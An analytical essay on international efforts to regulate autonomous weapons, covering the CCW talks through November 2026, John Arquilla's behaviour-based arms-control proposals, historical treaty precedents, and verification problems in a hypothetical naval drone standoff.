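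### The UN talks by late 2026

Arquilla got the international talks he asked for. Delegates to the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 but have yet to agree even to negotiate a treaty. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries stopped any move towards binding rules at the previous review conference, in December 2021.

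The expert group did better than that record suggests. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of meetings over three years, it adopted a report by consensus. In den Bosch summarised the report at a preparatory meeting the following week, which the United Nations transcribed as *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Besides the definition, the report affirms that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, requires human judgement and control to ensure their lawful use, and lists ways to reduce risks. None of this is binding. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute, and Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how people should exercise control.

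Three of the countries that matter most want different things from the next stage:

- Russia sees no convincing argument for new prohibitions or restrictions. It accepts human control but wants each state to decide what form that takes.
- The United States wants experts to spend several more years clarifying how existing law applies, while states voluntarily exchange information about their practice. It largely favours leaving controls to individual governments, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian.
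- China supports developing rules within the CCW and asked in September for a next step acceptable to everyone. In 2018 it backed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly, as machines that nobody can switch off, for example, that few armies would want one.

Many smaller countries wanted to go further. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations at the review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules there and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

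The decision came before dawn on 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes in detail how the majority gave up its demand for a binding protocol step by step overnight. The account is partisan, since Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning the draft still asked states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. States now have until 2028 to elaborate an instrument that may or may not be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", ABC News reports, while conceding that the glass might be half empty.

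The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, has been much more favourable. On 1 December 2025, it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In October 2026, 163 states supported another, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such resolutions are not binding, and major military powers have not always supported them. In 2023, when 164 states voted in favour at the committee stage, Russia and India voted against and China abstained, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*.

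Arquilla's pessimism about a ban has so far proved justified, though mostly for a reason he did not give. The talks have stalled because powerful states refuse to be bound, and no one has yet had to test whether inspectors could detect cheating. As a fallback, he argued that states should at least accept that robots must operate within the laws of armed conflict. Russia and the United States both accept this, but they use it to argue against new rules.

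Supporters of a treaty could now leave the CCW and write one without the countries that object, as supporters of a landmine ban did, and Løvold wants them to. At the September meeting, South Africa, which favours negotiations, warned against moving the talks elsewhere, and South Korea stressed the need to keep the major states involved. A treaty without the objecting countries could come sooner and contain real prohibitions, but it would at first leave out most of the countries whose weapons Arquilla listed in 2015.

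## Could rules on behaviour restrain military AI where limits on weapons fail?

Rules on behaviour could probably restrain some uses of military AI, mainly those an opponent can see. Arquilla has argued for such rules since the mid-1990s, but he designed them for cyber weapons, and they need major changes to work for autonomous ones.

Most well-known arms treaties are structural, meaning they limit which weapons a state may have. Inspectors check compliance by counting the weapons, as Americans and Russians did with nuclear missiles. Some treaties also limit a weapon's capabilities, such as a missile's range or payload (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024). Behaviour-based arms control, which Arquilla also calls operational arms control, lets states keep the technology but limits what they do with it. One example is a promise not to hack power stations.

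### Why he gave up on counting

In the preface to *Bitskrieg*, Arquilla calls information technology "multi-use" because the same computers serve commerce, public services, social life and war. Counting laptops would reveal nothing about a country's hackers, and banning laptops would wreck its economy. According to The Strategy Bridge, the book also rules out structural limits on the grounds that cyber weapons are cheap to acquire. Arquilla concludes that agreements have to govern acts.

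Others agree with him, at least about the counting. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Agreements to Constrain Cyberconflict* states that "cyberattack is a behavior rather than a technology", but expresses doubt that a binding convention would work.

The argument applies only partly to military AI. The chips, cameras and programs have both civilian and military uses, and a drone that surveys crops can carry a grenade. But weapons such as the Harpy and the Phalanx have no civilian use, and inspectors could count them if governments allowed it. The difficulty with these weapons is that their software determines how much they do by themselves.

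In 2011 Arquilla proposed two rules for cyber weapons. States would agree not to attack civilian infrastructure, and they would pledge no first use. In his conclusion, the pledge covers only first attacks on another country's civilian infrastructure, so armies could still hack each other. He thought an early surprise attack on an enemy's military networks might even be ethically acceptable, since it could make the war shorter and less bloody, but he worried that a country crippled this way might respond with weapons of mass destruction.

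### The missed chance with Russia

Arquilla traces the idea of behaviour-based cyber arms control to the Russians he met in the mid-1990s. In *Moving Beyond the Cold War* (2015), he recalls that they wanted a process for avoiding hostile "incidents in cyberspace". He thinks the admiral who led them was drawing on efforts to prevent incidents at sea, the subject of a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies.

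Arquilla liked the proposal and recommended further talks. He writes that the Pentagon "hooted down" the recommendation because officials thought the Russians were far behind and playing for time. He replied that they would soon catch up, according to Security Boulevard's *Author Q&A* (2021), and he believes they have since overtaken the United States. When readers of the 2015 column accused him of spreading anti-Russian propaganda, he answered that Russia's skill at cyberwar resulted partly from American intransigence.

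Arquilla may be right that the United States missed an opportunity, but the story rests largely on his own account. The United States also had a better reason for caution than the one he reports. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty against such weapons. A cyber pact without inspections would have relied on the same kind of promise.

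Others besides Arquilla wanted a cyber treaty. *A Cyber Warfare Convention?* quotes an August 2010 speech at the Naval Postgraduate School in which Richard Clarke, who had served three American presidents, called for serious thought about one. Five years later, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping discussed a ban on attacking each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The Wilson Center described the ban as potentially the first cyber arms control agreement.

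Arquilla welcomed the discussion in an October 2015 column for Communications of the ACM, and admitted he was hardly impartial, having proposed no first use in cyberwar himself in 1999. But he found three flaws:

- The pledge would apply only in peacetime, and an attack that starts a war also ends the peacetime. He suggested that states could still confine such an attack to targets of military value.
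- Breaking into a power grid to spy looks the same as breaking in to prepare an attack. A third country could also attack and leave evidence pointing to someone else.
- A pact on infrastructure would do little about the theft of commercial secrets. Obama and Xi did separately promise not to engage in it knowingly.

The second flaw turned out to be serious. In February 2024 American agencies said that a Chinese state-backed group, Volt Typhoon, had broken into American power, water and transport networks so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. Even if the accusation is true, a pledge not to attack would not clearly have forbidden the intrusion, because the group had not yet switched anything off.

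### Does he apply these rules to autonomous weapons?

In his main statements on autonomous weapons, Arquilla does not extend the principle of no first use to them. In "Meet A.I. Joe" he called for talks on "robotic arms control agreements", but the only content he specified for the agreements was a minimum demand that robots observe the laws of armed conflict.

Arquilla is clearer in his Security Boulevard interview of August 2021, where he discusses cyber weapons and AI separately. He wants a behaviour-based pact for cyber weapons. On AI, he predicts that the UN effort to outlaw lethal autonomous weapons "will falter", as most efforts to eliminate weapons have, "from the longbow to nukes". He would rather hold AI to the same laws of war as people. Those laws are also rules on behaviour, but they are existing law rather than a new agreement.

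Arquilla told Cyber Talk in September 2021 that some nations have autonomous mini-submarines that can find and cut the fibre-optic cables on the seabed, with potentially catastrophic economic results. A rule against attacking civilian infrastructure would cover such an attack whether it was carried out with a virus or a robot. An agreement can define cable-cutting without mentioning AI.

If diplomats applied Arquilla's 2011 rules unchanged to autonomous weapons, the rules would forbid a swarm from striking a power station first but allow it to strike a destroyer first. They would not cover the accidental naval clash that he and Denning feared in 2019.

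### Are the chemical and biological treaties good models?

Arquilla's models are the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. He points out that many countries could make these weapons, but nearly all have promised not to.

But both treaties forbid making and keeping the weapons, as he acknowledges when he writes that signatories promise "never to make or use such devices". They are fairly successful bans, which is hard to reconcile with his remark about the longbow in the same interview where he praises them. The chemical treaty also relies on counting. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors had verified the destruction of all of it by July 2023.

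In Arquilla's defence, both treaties do restrict substances according to their intended use. Chlorine purifies water but also killed soldiers at Ypres in 1915, so the chemical treaty lets states have toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, in amounts that suit those purposes. The biological treaty has a similar test. This is a sensible way to handle multi-use technology, but it would help less with autonomous weapons, because an army that buys a Harpy openly intends to use it in war. A treaty on these weapons would have to separate acceptable from unacceptable uses within war.

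The 1925 Geneva Protocol is a better precedent for his idea. It prohibited the use of gas and germ weapons in war but not their possession. Many states reserved the right to reply in kind, which made it in effect a pledge of no first use. In the Second World War, Britain, Germany and the United States all held large stocks of gas but did not use it on each other's troops. But Italy had used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate on the same scale. This kind of restraint is more plausible between the United States and China than between either of them and a small country.

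Other rules on conduct collapsed in the same war. A 1936 agreement barred submarines from sinking merchant ships before putting the crew and passengers in a place of safety. Germany had accepted the rule but soon abandoned it, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main advantage. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue that arms control depends partly on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness. The submarine rule required navies to give up a great deal of military value, and a rule that made every swarm wait for human permission would require the same of armed forces.

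The biological treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people despite it. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with Cyber Arms Control* argues that even very intrusive inspections would have been inadequate, and that cyber weapons would be harder still to monitor because they are not physical. It accepts that a ban on especially indiscriminate attacks might have symbolic value. This may understate what a ban can do, because the biological treaty gave most countries a reason never to start a weapons programme. An article in China-US Focus says that the first nuclear agreements, in 1963 and 1968, came after two decades of slow learning and left many problems unsolved.

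### Hidden attackers and open battlefields

A state is less likely to keep a promise that it can break undetected. Arquilla accepts that cyber attackers can hide, and told OODA Loop that a victim may even be misled about who is responsible. His answer is better forensics. He also argues that if Russia signed a pact, hackers sheltering there would lose their protection, though this assumes that Russia would enforce the pact against people it finds useful.

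Burgers and Robinson, in *Keep Dreaming*, think cyber arms control is not viable at all. One difficulty is that governments increasingly treat attack as the best form of cyber defence, so each would have an excuse for attacking first.

Attackers who use drones have more trouble hiding, because drones leave wreckage and often a radar track. But wreckage does not always settle who was responsible. When drones and missiles hit Saudi oil plants in September 2019, Yemen's Houthi movement claimed responsibility, while the United States and several European governments blamed Iran, which denied it. Investigators can also identify a drone's maker without learning whether a person chose its target.

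In 2011, Arquilla conceded that it was difficult to see how behaviour-based controls on cyberwar could be imposed on the battlefield, since the side better at cyberwar would gain an advantage and might end the fighting sooner. His solution was to protect civilian infrastructure and leave cyberwar between armed forces unrestricted. Autonomous weapons are mostly battlefield weapons, so the same solution would leave most of their uses unregulated.

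Armies have already begun to use autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes ten autonomous drones that struck a field near the eastern city of Bakhmut about two years earlier and killed at least two combatants. It was probably the first time such drones had killed anyone. He also reports that autonomous weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. A worldwide pledge never to be the first to use autonomous weapons therefore comes too late, though two countries could still make such a pledge to each other.

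Rules on behaviour could still work despite this concession, because soldiers do follow some rules in battle. In the Second World War, Germany and the Western Allies mostly followed the rules on prisoners of war with each other, partly because each held the other's men, but Germany and the Soviet Union treated each other's prisoners atrociously. Rules for autonomous weapons would probably hold best where both sides could suffer from a breach and neither needed the forbidden act to win. A rule to spare people who surrender fits these conditions better than a rule that a defensive swarm must wait for orders.

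### Two fleets in the South China Sea

A hypothetical case, not taken from Arquilla, shows how differently the rules would work. An American and a Chinese squadron are following each other through the South China Sea, 20 miles apart. Each has about 200 armed drones that can fly under human orders or autonomously.

Under a treaty that allowed each squadron 100 drones, radar would show how many were in the air but not how many were in crates below deck. Inspectors could go aboard and count them, but the number is a military secret, because an enemy who knew that a squadron had exactly 100 defensive drones would know to send 150. Daley (2026) discusses the same dilemma in monitoring the training of AI models in *Proving the Negative*, in which the access that reassures a rival can also expose weaknesses. In the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, the United States asked for seven inspections a year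 and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspecting.

A ban on autonomy would be even harder to check. A drone that has picked its own target looks the same as one that is obeying an officer. Radio silence is weak evidence of autonomy, since the drone may be following a route that someone programmed before launch. Inspectors who read the software would learn how to fool it, and the crew could load another version after the inspectors left.

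Now suppose that the two countries agree only that no drone may attack without a human order unless the other side has attacked first. Both squadrons would record when and where the first drone struck. They could not observe whether an officer had ordered the strike, but a country that used this as an excuse would be admitting to a deliberate attack. This rule is easier to check than the other two, although a violation can be proved only after the damage is done.

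However, it would not prevent an accidental clash. If a Chinese drone lost power and fell towards an American destroyer, both swarms could open fire even though each program had followed its instructions.

A rule about distance would give more warning. If armed drones had to stay five miles from the other side's crewed ships, radar would show a breach before anyone fired. A drone flying at 100 miles an hour would take three minutes to cover that distance, long enough for an officer to radio the other ship, though a faster drone would leave less time. The Russian admiral seems to have had something close to this in mind. The 1972 agreement told American and Soviet captains not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships. Sailors could see and photograph violations, and the two navies met every year to discuss complaints. The American and Chinese navies accepted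 a voluntary code with similar advice in 2014, but its drafters had crewed ships in mind.

### What governments have agreed so far

Governments have adopted several behavioural measures for military AI, none of which is binding or has inspectors. The broadest is a political declaration that the United States launched in February 2023. States that endorse it say they will use military AI lawfully, test it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. It works more as a code of good practice among friendly states than as a restraint on rivals. UN discussions have since expanded to include a new forum on military AI, according to *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026).

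The United States and China have made narrower promises to each other. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country could check the other's command system, but the promise was easy to make because no leader is eager to hand that decision to a computer.

Donald Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, says the understanding covers major strikes and notes that neither side has explained how it will work. "Involved" is a weak word that could mean an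 officer approves each target, or only that someone activated the swarm earlier that day.

The two leaders had also agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. If military officers took part, they could use it to review near misses, as the American and Soviet navies did at their yearly meetings.

Paul Scharre's "circuit breakers" are still only an idea. He spoke on the 80,000 Hours podcast about a possible "battlefield singularity", a term some Chinese scholars use for the point at which war moves too fast for people to control. The comparison is with share trading. In May 2010 automated trading helped to send American share prices down by about 9% and most of the way back up within an hour, and exchanges now halt trading automatically when a price moves too quickly. No outside body can halt a battle in this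 way, so each navy would have to build the pause into its own weapons. A swarm of drones might stop after the first exchange of fire until an officer restarted it. No captain would accept that for the drones protecting the ship, but navies could apply it to attack drones.
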